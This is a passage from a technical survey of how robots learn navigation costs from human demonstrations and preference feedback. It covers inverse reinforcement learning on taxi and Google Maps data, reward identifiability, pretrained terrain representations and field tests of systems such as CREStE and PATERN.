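The new weights reproduce the demonstration, but they can still fail elsewhere. Suppose the person's true costs per metre are the original 1 for pavement, 2 for grass and 5 for flower bed. On the campus with only 25 m of grass to cross, they would take the grass, at a cost of 50 against 60 for the pavement. Under the learned weights, the pavement costs 2.53 and the grass 2.76, so the robot stays on the pavement, with a regret of 10. If the alternative to the pavement is 15 m of flower bed, its learned cost is only 1.82, so the robot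 drives through the flowers. The true cost is then 75 instead of 60, a regret of 15. The learned weights make grass too costly and flower beds not costly enough, relative to pavement, because they still depend heavily on their initial values.

With more steps on the same demonstration, the weights never settle, because the model can always raise the probability of the pavement route a little further. By the tenth step the pavement weight is negative, so a planner could keep lowering its route's cost by going back and forth on the pavement for ever. Ratliff and colleagues prevent this by resetting negative weights to zero. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each weight by a positive factor instead of adding to it, so a weight that starts positive stays positive. They also penalise large weights, which keeps the model from fitting a few demonstrations too closely.

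Suppose the robot later comes to a path covered in mulch. None of the three routes contained mulch, so its expected and demonstrated totals were both zero, and so was its gradient. Its weight is still 1, which places mulch between pavement and grass only because the programmer started every weight at 1. A penalty on large weights could make this worse by pulling the mulch weight towards zero, giving mulch the lowest weight of any surface. Ratliff and colleagues suggest pulling the weights towards a prior belief instead, but then somebody has to supply that belief. If mulch had covered a route that the person could have taken but didn't, its expected total would have been above zero and its weight would have risen. IRL by itself gives no information about a surface that was on none of the available routes, so the robot needs features that mulch shares with surfaces it has seen people choose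 or avoid.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum-entropy IRL to model how taxi drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in and around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They fitted the traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. They described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind.

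| Method | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips matching for at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Turn-by-turn IRL assigns probabilities to the actions at each junction, based on the lowest-cost route onward from there. If one turn leads to a single route, the other leads to two, and all three routes cost the same, the single route gets a probability of 50% and the others get 25% each. These probabilities can change on the return trip because the junctions come in a different order. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. This is more consistent, but near-duplicate routes get extra probability in total, which is the weakness described earlier for choices among similar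 options.

Maximum-entropy IRL was significantly better than the other methods on both measures. All the IRL methods beat the fastest route, but the best model did so by only about six points of shared distance.

As *Navigate Like a Cabbie* points out, the weights apply to kinds of road, so they also give a cost to streets that nobody in the data had visited. But the published tests used new trips in the same city and did not test unvisited streets separately. The companion model also gave each road segment its own weight to capture anything the shared features missed, and those weights cannot carry over to another city.

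To study context, the researchers also asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose between familiar routes in six situations, including rush hour and just after snow. For one pair of endpoints, 15 of them changed their route at least once. In the taxi data, adding the time, the day and live traffic reports raised the accuracy of predicting the next turn from 91.0% to 93.2%. The model learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it predicted a typical driver's choice and did not distinguish between drivers with different preferences.

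### A worldwide road network

Maximum-entropy IRL takes a lot of computation on large maps because the learner must repeat the sweeps at every update. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports training a model on a network of about 200 million states with 110 million recorded trips. The researchers believed this was the largest published real-world study of IRL at the time. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each, and merged road segments that offered no choice of direction.

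Their main algorithm, receding-horizon inverse planning, limits the slow probabilistic calculation to a fixed number of steps, H, from the demonstrated path. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the lowest-cost remaining route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. With H = 0, the method reduces to a form of maximum-margin planning, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. A horizon of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may choose routes in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives with some care and relying on a rough idea of the rest.

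The baseline planner took the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Compared with this baseline, the model matched the driver's route exactly on about 16% more car trips worldwide and 24% more two-wheeler trips in a smaller set of cities. In absolute terms, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips.

Very little of this came from the receding horizon. In nine test cities, it matched 50.3% of car trips, against 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL with the same form of reward. The form of the reward made much more difference:

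| Reward, with receding-horizon planning | Car trips matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Separate adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% |

The hand-tuned planner matched 42.7% in these cities. A separate adjustment can correct an error in the map. For example, one road in Nottingham counted as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned adjustment offset the mistaken penalty. But such an adjustment is useless on a road outside the training data. For a robot going somewhere new, the neural network's 46.3% is a better guide to what might carry over, though that figure also comes from familiar cities.

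Accuracy fell when the researchers applied each region's model to other regions. They attribute this to local differences in preference, which is plausible, but a model fitted closely to one region's roads and map errors would also do worse elsewhere. Another limitation is that the demonstrations came from people using the app's navigation. Some drivers presumably followed its suggested route, in which case their trips partly reflect the old planner's costs rather than their own.

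### What happens when actions have different effects

A reward can also fail to transfer because the robot's actions no longer have the same results, as when rain makes a ramp slippery. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first consider the case where nothing changes. If people choose noisily, exactly as the learner assumes, and the data are unlimited, then all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank every policy in the training environment in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm there. If people instead always choose perfectly, the rewards that fit agree only on which behaviour is best. A person who never leaves the pavement doesn't show whether they would rather cross the grass or the flowers, which the robot needs to know if the pavement is closed. Occasional lapses would help the robot learn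 this, because a noisy person makes bad choices less often than mediocre ones.

None of this carries over to an environment with different dynamics. Suppose a person assigns a cost of 1 to reaching the top of a ramp and 11 to sliding back. In dry weather they slip one time in ten, so an attempt costs 2 on average. A reward that assigns a cost of 2 to every attempt, whatever the outcome, fits their behaviour equally well, because they have to decide before they know the outcome. In the rain they slip half the time, so the true average cost rises to 6, but the alternative reward still gives 2. If a detour costs 4, a robot that learned the alternative reward takes the ramp, although the person would take the detour.

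In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved more generally that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, you can choose any average values for the robot's actions and find a reward that produces them and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. Skalse and Abate extended the result with a measure of distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. They showed that even if the dynamics differ in only one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

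This worst-case result concerns what the data fail to exclude, and a learner that favours simple rewards may do a good deal better. The proof also relies on rewards that can depend on where an action ends up. A cost map that gives each cell a fixed cost does not allow the trade between slipping and succeeding, which removes this source of ambiguity. However, such a map cannot represent a dislike of slipping as such.

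The guarantees for the unchanged environment also assume that the behavioural model is right. Real people discount the future differently from the standard models and react to risk, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward. The same data may not be enough to learn the behavioural model as well, because a person who keeps to the pavement may dislike grass and choose well, or love grass and choose badly every time. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model that fits a single stream of behaviour does not rule out all such degenerate answers.

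### Rewards meant to survive the change

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to learn a reward that still works under new dynamics. It trains two components against each other. A policy tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a discriminator tries to tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. The discriminator's score contains a term of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

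The learner keeps g, which depends only on the state, as the reward. The function h is there to absorb potential shaping and can be discarded afterwards.

The courtyard example shows why this separation could help. Suppose the learner attaches the 10 points to driving forward at the gate. This shaping is harmless as long as the gate opens, but if somebody locks the gate, the robot earns 10 points each time it drives into it. A reward that depends only on where the robot is doesn't give it this reason to keep pushing. However, the method's guarantee requires the true reward to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues later gave more general conditions under which such rewards are identifiable.

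Learning the reward at all has been difficult in practice. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, adapted adversarial IRL to learn from observations without action labels. It had negligible success on simulated manipulation tasks, so they did not try it on real robot arms. Their own method, MPAIL2, also learns its reward adversarially, but it plans with a learned model of how the scene changes and reuses all its past experience. On a real arm, it learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes. The best saved version succeeded 82% of the time and the final version 68%.

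Han and colleagues then changed the direction in which the arm had to place or push the object and continued training from the existing networks.

| New task | Version | From earlier networks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing | Best saved | 94% | 53% |
| Placing | Final | 47% | 43% |
| Pushing | Best saved | 90% | 88% |
| Pushing | Final | 64% | 80% |

Earlier training clearly helped with placing if someone can pick out the best version, but otherwise it did not help reliably. Each condition had only three training runs. All the networks, including the model of the scene, carried over and kept learning, so the results do not show that the reward itself transferred.

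### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching people act on the same preferences under different conditions can also reduce the ambiguity. The person's choice of pavement on the first campus showed only that grass costs more than 1.5 times as much per metre as pavement. If they then cross 25 m of grass on a second campus to avoid 60 m of pavement, grass must also cost less than 2.4 times as much.

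Cao and colleagues proved a much stronger result for people who act noisily and whose behaviour is fully known. Their behaviour in two environments with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided the environments have sufficiently different dynamics or different discount factors. In a single environment, the learner cannot separate the immediate reward of an action from the value of the place it leads to. A second environment helps when the same action leads somewhere else, because this changes the value of the destination but not the immediate reward.

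The leftover constant is harmless in their setting, where people never stop acting and every policy collects it equally often. For a robot whose trip ends at a door, a constant cost per step would penalise longer routes. The taxi and Google Maps models avoid this problem by fixing the cost at zero after arrival.

How different the environments are matters as much as how many there are. If two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating people's behaviour lead to large errors in the inferred reward. It therefore makes sense to choose the next environment deliberately, as Villin and colleagues do when they select which dynamics to ask an expert about.

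Comparisons can also supply information about the reward that demonstrations leave out. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers, noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every physically possible step. The proof assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the learner infers the strength of a preference from how often people contradict themselves. It also requires people to answer some unusual questions, such as whether a single step is better than doing nothing.

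Combining environments only works if the same preferences lie behind the behaviour in each. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no reward fits both sets of demonstrations. With real data, that could happen because the drivers had different preferences, as a courier on one campus and a groundskeeper on the other might, or because the behavioural model is wrong. It may not be possible to tell which from the routes alone.

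## Building on pretrained representations

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from features such as metres driven on grass, but a camera supplies only pixels. The robot must first turn those pixels into a representation of the ground, and its costs can depend only on the information in that representation. If mulch and bare soil have the same representation, feedback cannot teach the robot to treat them differently. A robot that has learned that people avoid bark chippings will assign a high cost to mulch it has never been shown if the two have similar representations.

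Researchers have used fixed terrain classes, embeddings learned from the robot's own driving, and features from models pretrained on internet images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an observation, and similar things are meant to get similar numbers.

### Fixed terrain classes

A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a class from a list, such as pavement, grass or gravel, and the planner looks up a cost for each class. People can read the resulting map easily, and an operator who changes their mind about grass only has to change one number. Sikand and colleagues object that somebody must list every class in advance, that mixtures such as grassy dirt belong to no class, and that training requires images that people have labelled in detail.

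In 2021 they compared their own system, VRL-PAP, with a segmentation-based planner from the US Army Research Laboratory on four campus routes. The segmentation planner needed between 2 and 4 interventions per route on average, and VRL-PAP needed none. The segmentation planner had trouble with short shrubs and smooth dirt, neither of which was in its training data. But VRL-PAP had trained on other drives around the same part of campus, so some of its advantage came from local experience.

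### Embeddings from the robot's own driving

VRL-PAP describes each patch of ground with six numbers and no class name. It learns them from drives that nobody has labelled, using sets of three image patches:

- an anchor, which shows a spot the person later drove over
- a similar patch, which shows the same spot from a different position
- a dissimilar patch, which shows a spot on a shorter route that the person could have taken but didn't.

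The robot works out the shorter route itself and uses it only if no solid obstacle blocks it. Training then reduces the loss

L = max(d(anchor, similar) − d(anchor, dissimilar) + δ, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and δ is a margin. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero once the dissimilar patch is at least 1 further from the anchor than the similar patch is. A second small network learns the costs in much the same way, by making ground the person avoided cost more than ground they drove over, again by a margin.

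The robot drove straight onto gravel when it first encountered it, although the operators wanted it to avoid gravel. Three more demonstrations of avoiding gravel, on a different route and totalling 47 seconds of driving, corrected this. That is very little effort, but the robot did not extend its preferences to gravel without new demonstrations.

VRL-PAP treats every shortcut the driver didn't take as ground the driver dislikes. If the driver takes a longer route to stay out of the wind, training will push apart the embeddings of two patches of the same pavement. The embedding also depends on one driver's preferences. Nothing in the loss separates grass from mulch if the driver avoided both, so the robot may be unable to tell them apart for a later operator who minds only mulch.

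Preferences play no part in the embedding that Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *STERLING*, trained for a four-legged robot. Any driving will do, including aimless wandering. For each half-metre patch that the robot walked on, the researchers collected camera views from up to 20 earlier positions, together with up to two seconds of readings from its motion, joint and touch sensors. One network encoded the images and another encoded the body readings. The training objective had three parts:

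- Two views of the same patch should get similar embeddings, and so should a view and the matching body readings.
- Each number in the embedding should vary from patch to patch.
- Different numbers should not carry the same information.

Requiring the embeddings to vary stops the networks from making them all agree by giving every patch the same one. The method therefore doesn't need dissimilar patches, so it doesn't have to guess what the driver was avoiding.

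After the embedding is trained, a clustering program groups the patches by their embeddings, the operator ranks samples from the groups, and a small network turns the ranking into costs. In one environment, the operator first ranked pavement above grass and then ranked them equally, with bushes last both times. The robot followed both sets of preferences using the same embedding.

Karnan and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot reached the goal without touching any ground the operator liked less than the ground on their own route. STERLING succeeded in all five trials in each of seven settings, as did a network trained with terrain labels. GANav, a segmentation network trained on a public dataset, succeeded in every trial in three settings and in none in three others, as we would expect if its fixed list of classes suits some places and not others. A method that used the robot's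 vibrations directly as the cost succeeded in only 14 of 35 trials. An operator may want the robot to avoid ground that is smooth to walk on, such as a lawn.

The tests used the same eight kinds of terrain as the training data, so they show that the robot could recognise familiar terrain in new places, but they don't show that it could handle new kinds of terrain. The robot also has to walk on a surface to learn about it, so the method is poorly suited to surfaces it should avoid, such as flower beds or deep mud.

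Pretraining on internet images did not automatically improve results at that point. Karnan and colleagues also grouped patches using features from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large labelled collection of photographs. These groups matched the true terrain types less well than STERLING's did, although STERLING's image encoder had only a quarter of a million parameters. A general network represents many things that don't matter for telling gravel from mulch, and these can dominate when a program groups images by overall similarity.

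### From internet images to an overhead map

Pretrained models are attractive mainly for their coverage. No robot will walk on every surface or pass every kind of pushchair, bollard and kerb ramp, but internet images contain most of them. The simplest way to use such a model is to freeze it and train only a small cost network on its output. SPACER, the newer system from Mao and colleagues, has a frozen image encoder of this kind.

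CREStE, by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses distillation, training a smaller network to reproduce the output of a larger one. It draws on two large models. DINOv2 learned to represent images without human labels, and its features tend to be similar for similar things even when it has no label for them. Segment Anything 2 outlines the separate objects in an image or video.

CREStE's encoder has 25.5 million parameters and takes one camera image and a sparse set of laser distance measurements. It learns to predict DINOv2's features across the image and to fill in the missing distances. With a distance for every point, it can place each image feature in the correct 10 cm wide cell of an overhead grid.

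This first grid has gaps where objects block the view, and features in the wrong cells where the distance estimates are off. Another part of the encoder fills the gaps and cleans up the misplaced features. Its training targets come from Segment Anything 2, which outlines the objects in each training image. The outlines are projected onto the overhead grid using the laser data and merged as the robot moves past. The encoder then learns to give cells similar features if they belong to the same object and different features if they don't.

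Each cell has 65 numbers: 32 for stationary things, 32 for moving things and one for the height of the ground. People label nothing at this stage, though the software still uses a fixed list of common categories, such as vehicles and pedestrians, to find moving things.

Zhang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a reward network with half a million parameters, which gives each cell a reward based on its own numbers and those around it. Only about 2% of the system's parameters therefore depend on the demonstrations and on people's judgements. This makes it harder for the system to distort its description of the world to fit a few particular routes, which is a risk with only three hours of driving to learn from. However, the reward network cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost.

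### Finding and marking bad alternatives

The reward network first trains on the demonstrations alone, using inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then plans a route through each training scene, and a program measures the Hausdorff distance between the plan and the route the person drove. If the distance is above a threshold, a person reviews the scene.

For each of these scenes, the program creates about ten alternatives to the driver's route, each made by shifting a few points sideways and joining them into a new path with the same start and end. An annotator looks at the camera image and an overhead picture, then marks the bad paths. Zhang and colleagues report that some of the marked paths hit obstacles or entered the road, which nearly everyone would reject, while others broke the operator's own preferences, for instance by crossing unwanted terrain or passing too close to a sharp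 kerb.

Marking two or three bad paths in each of 600 scenes, or 3% of the training data, took about two hours. The reward network is then retrained from scratch on both the demonstrations and the marked paths. This cycle can repeat until the robot's plans agree with the driver's.

Selecting scenes by distance saves a lot of labelling, but distance only roughly indicates whether a plan is unacceptable. A plan on the other side of a wide pavement may be acceptable despite being far from the driver's route. Nobody reviews a plan that stays within the threshold, even though it may clip a flower bed.

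### The counterfactual objective

The reward network learns by increasing

D = R(expert) − [α R(bad) + (1 − α) R(plan)]

R(expert) is the total reward of the route the person drove, R(bad) is the total for the paths marked as bad, and R(plan) is the total for the robot's own behaviour under the current rewards. As the rewards change, the robot replans to make R(plan) as large as it can. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

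At α = 0, training compares the person's route only with the robot's current plan. Abbeel and Ng introduced this approach in 2004. At α = 1, training compares the person's route only with the marked paths. This is ordinary preference learning, and it does nothing to correct a bad plan that resembles none of the marked paths. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 for the first round and 0.5 afterwards, and report that a range of values worked.

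The three campus routes show the difference. Suppose the person takes the pavement, the robot currently plans to cross the grass, and an annotator has marked the flower bed route as bad. If each surface has one cost, the gradient of D with respect to that cost, with lengths in tens of metres, is:

| | Pavement | Grass | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in training | Driven by the person | Robot's current plan | Marked as bad |
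| α = 0 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | −6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| α = 1 | −6 | 0 | 3 |

A positive number raises the cost. At α = 0, the flower bed's cost does not change until the robot plans to drive through the flowers. At α = 1, the grass cost does not change even though the robot is about to cross the lawn. At α = 0.5, training corrects the current mistake and raises the cost of a mistake the robot hasn't made yet. The contributions of the three routes cancel where all three overlap, as they do near the start and the door.

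If the person's route is worth at least as much as the marked paths and at least as much as the robot's plan, it is also worth at least as much as any weighted average of the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the route to that average is 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

Zhang and colleagues simplified this in two ways. Their derivation uses the worst value of α in each scene, but they used one fixed value throughout. They also maximised D itself rather than the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gradient fades once the person's route is well ahead, and at D = 3 it is below 5% of its full strength. Maximising D directly keeps the gradient from fading, so making all the rewards more extreme would keep increasing D. An added training penalty on rewards that change too steeply limits this.

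The objective treats all the marked paths alike, so a path that brushes past a kerb counts as much as one that runs into traffic. When every option is poor, the robot has little basis for choosing the least bad. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding comparisons between two bad paths.

### Field tests in Austin

The tests took place in Austin, Texas, with a small wheeled robot that followed rough GPS waypoints 10 m apart. Every system had the same module for avoiding solid obstacles. Operators stepped in when the robot was about to break general rules such as staying on the pavement and following crossing markings. The figures are interventions per 100 m:

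| System | Familiar sites (average of two) | Sherlock South (unseen) | Trader Joe's (unseen) | Hemphill Park (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 10.4 | 7.80 | 12.05 | 13.21 |
| PACER with obstacle avoidance | 9.1 | 7.67 | 17.93 | 9.47 |
| CREStE without marked paths or the tidied map | 11.4 | 5.65 | 14.87 | 11.11 |
| CREStE without marked paths | 7.7 | 2.41 | 10.49 | 8.57 |
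| CREStE without the tidied map | 4.6 | 2.04 | 7.83 | 2.16 |
| Full CREStE | 2.3 | 0.86 | 3.73 | 0.00 |

All four versions of CREStE used features distilled from DINOv2. The version that added only the demonstrations did barely better at the unseen sites (10.5 interventions per 100 m) than the planner that ignored the appearance of the ground (11.0). Good general features therefore helped very little until the system had a better way to learn which of them mattered. Tidying the map alone lowered the average to 7.2, the marked paths alone lowered it to 4.0, and the full system averaged 1.5.

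Marking the paths also took people two extra hours, and the researchers did not test whether two more hours of driving would have helped as much. I still expect marking paths to be the better use of the time, since people did it for scenes where the robot had gone wrong. The evidence is also limited because there were few runs and the unseen sites were in the same city as the familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times at another unseen site to compare sensors and encoders. The full system needed 0.76 interventions per 100 m. It needed 1.38 with a single camera and no laser, and 1.69 with a frozen copy of DINOv2 in place of the distilled encoder. The last two figures are well within each other's spread, so this is weak evidence for distilling the encoder rather than freezing it. The laser helped most when lens flare spoiled the camera image.

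CREStE completed the longest test, a 1.9 km loop absent from its training data, with one intervention. PACER with obstacle avoidance needed 48 interventions in 1,345 m before it ran out of time. It failed mostly at kerbs and in light and weather unlike those in its training data. The operator's input to PACER was a preference ranking of four surfaces (pavement, dirt, grass, rocks), which cannot tell the robot to avoid kerb edges. CREStE therefore did better both because its vision was better and because its cost function covers more than terrain.

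CREStE still gives every robot the same costs, although a legged robot can climb steps that would stop a wheeled one. It also plans only from the current view, so it keeps no record of passages that turned out to be dead ends.

### Why better features leave spurious cues in place

A robot can describe a scene well and still penalise the wrong part of it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward networks on comparisons between simulated trajectories, then let an agent optimise the learned reward. Some networks predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly but still produced poor behaviour. Irrelevant features that correlated with the preferences, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the scene all made the problem worse.

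The held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same collection as the training data and contained the same coincidences. Optimisation then took the agent into situations outside that collection, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. A route planner that minimises learned cost has a similar problem, since it will favour ground whose cost the model underestimates.

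The coffee example shows why richer features don't help by themselves. Suppose the cost of carrying coffee over an object is

C = w_laptop f_laptop + w_electronic f_electronic

where each feature is 1 if the description fits the object and 0 otherwise. If every electronic device in training was a laptop, the two features were always equal, and the evidence determines only the sum of the weights. Say that sum is 4. A penalty on the squares of the weights then splits it evenly, giving 2 and 2.

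Suppose the robot now encounters a phone. Only the electronic feature applies, so carrying coffee over the phone has a penalty of 2. If a detour has a penalty of 3, the robot goes over the phone. A person who cares about electronics in general would set the penalty for going over the phone at 4 and take the detour.

A richer representation might also record that each training laptop was grey and had a hinge. Four features now share the same total of 4, so each gets a weight of 1. A black phone without a hinge then has a cost of only 1, so the richer representation has made the error larger. A neural embedding does not separate these properties neatly, but the ambiguity is the same. A separate problem is that people may want things with similar features treated differently.

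CREStE's marked paths can resolve some of the ambiguity. They run through the same scene as the person's route, in the same light and at the same time of day, so none of these shared conditions can explain why one path is good and another bad. The marked paths help less with cues that vary with the ground itself. If all the pavements in training were pale and all the unwanted surfaces dark, the reward network could learn to prefer pale ground, and the marked paths would support that preference.

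### Asking a vision-language model for directions

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its general knowledge of pavements and roads might let it guide a robot without any training on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying a method called PIVOT to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received a satellite image showing the robot's position and goal, and a camera image with numbered circles marking possible directions. It replied with the number of a circle, and the obstacle-avoidance module drove the robot there.

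This needed 20 to 41 interventions per 100 m, depending on the site. At the unseen sites it averaged 30, compared with 11 for the planner that ignored appearance. It also took 34 to 57 seconds per 10 m, while CREStE took 13 to 15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge, but its pretraining rarely required it to select the parts that matter for steering a robot.

The prompt may explain some of the result. The model was told to keep away from objects and impassable ground, but the prompt left out staying on pavements and using crossings, which were among the rules that triggered interventions. The model was also told to answer directly, without analysis. A fairer test would state the operator's preferences and give the model time to reason. Vision-language models have also improved enormously since this test, so figures from one small model and one prompt are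 a poor guide to what a current model would do.

If a model steered well, that would show only that it had learned common preferences. Most people want a delivery robot to keep off the road, and a great deal of text and imagery reflects that. The model would still have to learn whether a particular groundskeeper minds the robot crossing the lawn in August.

### Pretraining the policy or the reward

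Pretraining can produce a whole policy, not only features. In *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation policy by imitation on thousands of hours of walking and driving videos from the web. Their software extracted the movements from the videos, so nobody had to label them. They report better navigation than earlier methods. However, the policy has no cost function for an operator with unusual preferences to adjust. It also learned from people's everyday movement, and a pedestrian's habits may not suit a 50 kg delivery robot.

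For robot arms, researchers have pretrained the reward model itself. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, and trained it to make three predictions from video and a written instruction:

- how far the task has progressed in each frame
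- whether the task is complete
- which of two videos carries out the instruction better.

For a successful demonstration, the progress target rises with time, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and start again. Earlier reward models of this type relied on progress labels and could make little use of failed attempts. The comparisons avoid this problem, since a successful attempt should rank above a failed one even if nobody can say how far the failed one got.

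Liang and colleagues made these comparisons without asking people for new judgements. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts, one of which got further. Others contain a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task. The rest contain a normal video and a copy with part of the action reversed, which imitates a robot undoing its own work.

Two of these design choices remove spurious cues. Every clip has eight frames, so the model can't use video length as a sign of quality. The videos of other tasks stop it from rewarding competent-looking movement that doesn't match the instruction.

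In six scenes outside the training data, the model ranked attempts by quality better than earlier reward models did, improving rank correlation by an average of 14%. It was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. When the researchers used its rewards to train robots or filter their training data, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those with the best alternative. The comparisons helped even when the training data contained only successful demonstrations.

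These are strong results for judging whether a robot has done its task, but "preference" has a narrow meaning here. None of the three kinds of pair compares two successful ways of doing the same task. A robot that carries coffee straight over a laptop and one that goes round it both deliver the coffee, and the training data contain no preference for the detour. Sampling eight frames from every clip also discards most of the information about speed, so the model would be poor at representing a preference for slow, careful movement. The reward network that Seneviratne and colleagues trained for CHOP is closer to what a planner needs in this respect, because people had compared the actual routes.

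A model like Robometer provides a term closer to J_goal than to J_preference in the planning objective. A robot arm could use it to check that the coffee has arrived, and choose its path using a separate cost learned from the person it works for. The progress score also needs checking in new settings, as the cup-stacking failure in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' tests showed.

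## Extending preferences to unfamiliar terrain

A robot that has learned an operator's preferences about pavement, grass and gravel comes to a path covered in mulch. A pretrained representation may place mulch close to bark chippings, but that doesn't help if the operator has expressed no preference about either. Researchers have developed two ways to get evidence about mulch itself. The robot can walk on the mulch and treat it like the known surface that feels most similar, or it can show the operator a picture of mulch and ask which surfaces they like more or less than it. Walking on the mulch needs no further input from the operator, but it works only if the ground is safe to step on and the operator's preferences depend on how ground feels.

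### Inheriting a preference by feel

In 2023, Karnan and colleagues developed the feel-based approach in a system called PATERN. They drove Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, by remote control for two hours over the three surfaces in the operator's ranking: concrete, grass and marble rocks.

PATERN has two small networks, each of which produces its own eight-number embedding. One takes an image patch of the ground, and the other takes two seconds of readings of the robot's rotation, vertical acceleration, joint positions and speeds, and how far its feet sink in. PATERN trains both with a margin loss like VRL-PAP's, on samples labelled by surface.

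Two more networks turn the embeddings into utilities, where a higher utility means a more desirable surface. One learns a visual utility that follows the operator's ranking, and the other learns a body utility that matches the visual utility at the same spot. For planning, the cost of a position is e^(−u), where u is the visual utility. The planner can't use the body utility because the robot can't feel ground it hasn't reached.

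When the robot walks onto a new surface, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compare the two utilities. They normally agree on familiar ground, so a large squared difference suggests that the ground looks new.
2. Record images and body readings from the same spots.
3. Group the new body embeddings and find the nearest known surface, provided it is within a distance of 1.
4. Give the new surface the operator's rank for that known surface.
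5. Retrain the visual embedding and the visual utility on the old and new data together.

Suppose the robot steps onto pebble pavement. It predicts a utility of 0.5 from the image, about what it would give marble rocks, but 2 from the body readings, about what it would give concrete. The planner has been using a cost of 0.61 for ground that should have a cost of about 0.14. If the new body embeddings are 0.4 from those of concrete and 1.8 from those of grass, the pebbles get the same rank as concrete. After retraining, the robot can recognise pebble pavement from a distance and plan a route along it. If the nearest surface's embeddings had been 1.3 away, the pebbles would not have got a rank from it.

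### Tests on campus and on a trail

Karnan and colleagues ran each method five times in each setting and measured the Hausdorff distance between the robot's path and a route a person drove. The table shows the averages, presumably in metres. The last column gives results for the daytime comparison model mentioned earlier, which had the operator's preferences for every surface.

| Site | New to PATERN | Before adapting | After adapting | Model with all preferences |
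|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble site, day | Pebble pavement | 2.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Pebble site, night | Pebble pavement, darkness | 2.29 | 1.10 | 2.74 |
| Bush site, day | Bushes, tree shadows | 2.31 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Bush site, night | Bushes, darkness | 5.76 | 0.76 | 6.75 |

By day, giving an unfamiliar surface the same preference as a known surface that felt similar to the robot worked almost as well as asking the operator about every surface. At the pebble site at night, this method also raised the share of the route on preferred ground from 71.6% to 98.2%.

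The night results show that feel is most useful when the camera image no longer looks familiar. Concrete feels the same after dark, so body readings can still identify it, and the operator has already said how much they like concrete. But the comparison with the daytime model is uneven. Karnan and colleagues retrained PATERN separately for each setting, using data from the robot's earlier runs there, whereas the daytime model had no images taken at night. The results therefore show that a robot can correct itself after visiting a place, but not that it will do well on its first visit.

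The robot also walked a 3-mile trail beside a river in Austin, where the operator preferred dirt, gravel and concrete to bushes, mulch and rocks. Before the walk, it adapted using about five minutes of extra data from dirt, bushes and mulch. During the hour-long walk, a person had to step in once because of the terrain, and could also take over at forks or to let people pass. The study didn't test any other method on the trail, so we don't know how much the adaptation helped.

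### When feel is a poor guide to preference

In these experiments, the robot had to guess a preference for only a handful of new surfaces, including pebble pavement, bushes, dirt and mulch. The guesses worked well enough for navigation, but comfort and preference mostly agree on these surfaces. Karnan and colleagues mention flower beds as a reason for having terrain preferences, but a flower bed with soft soil may feel much like a lawn.

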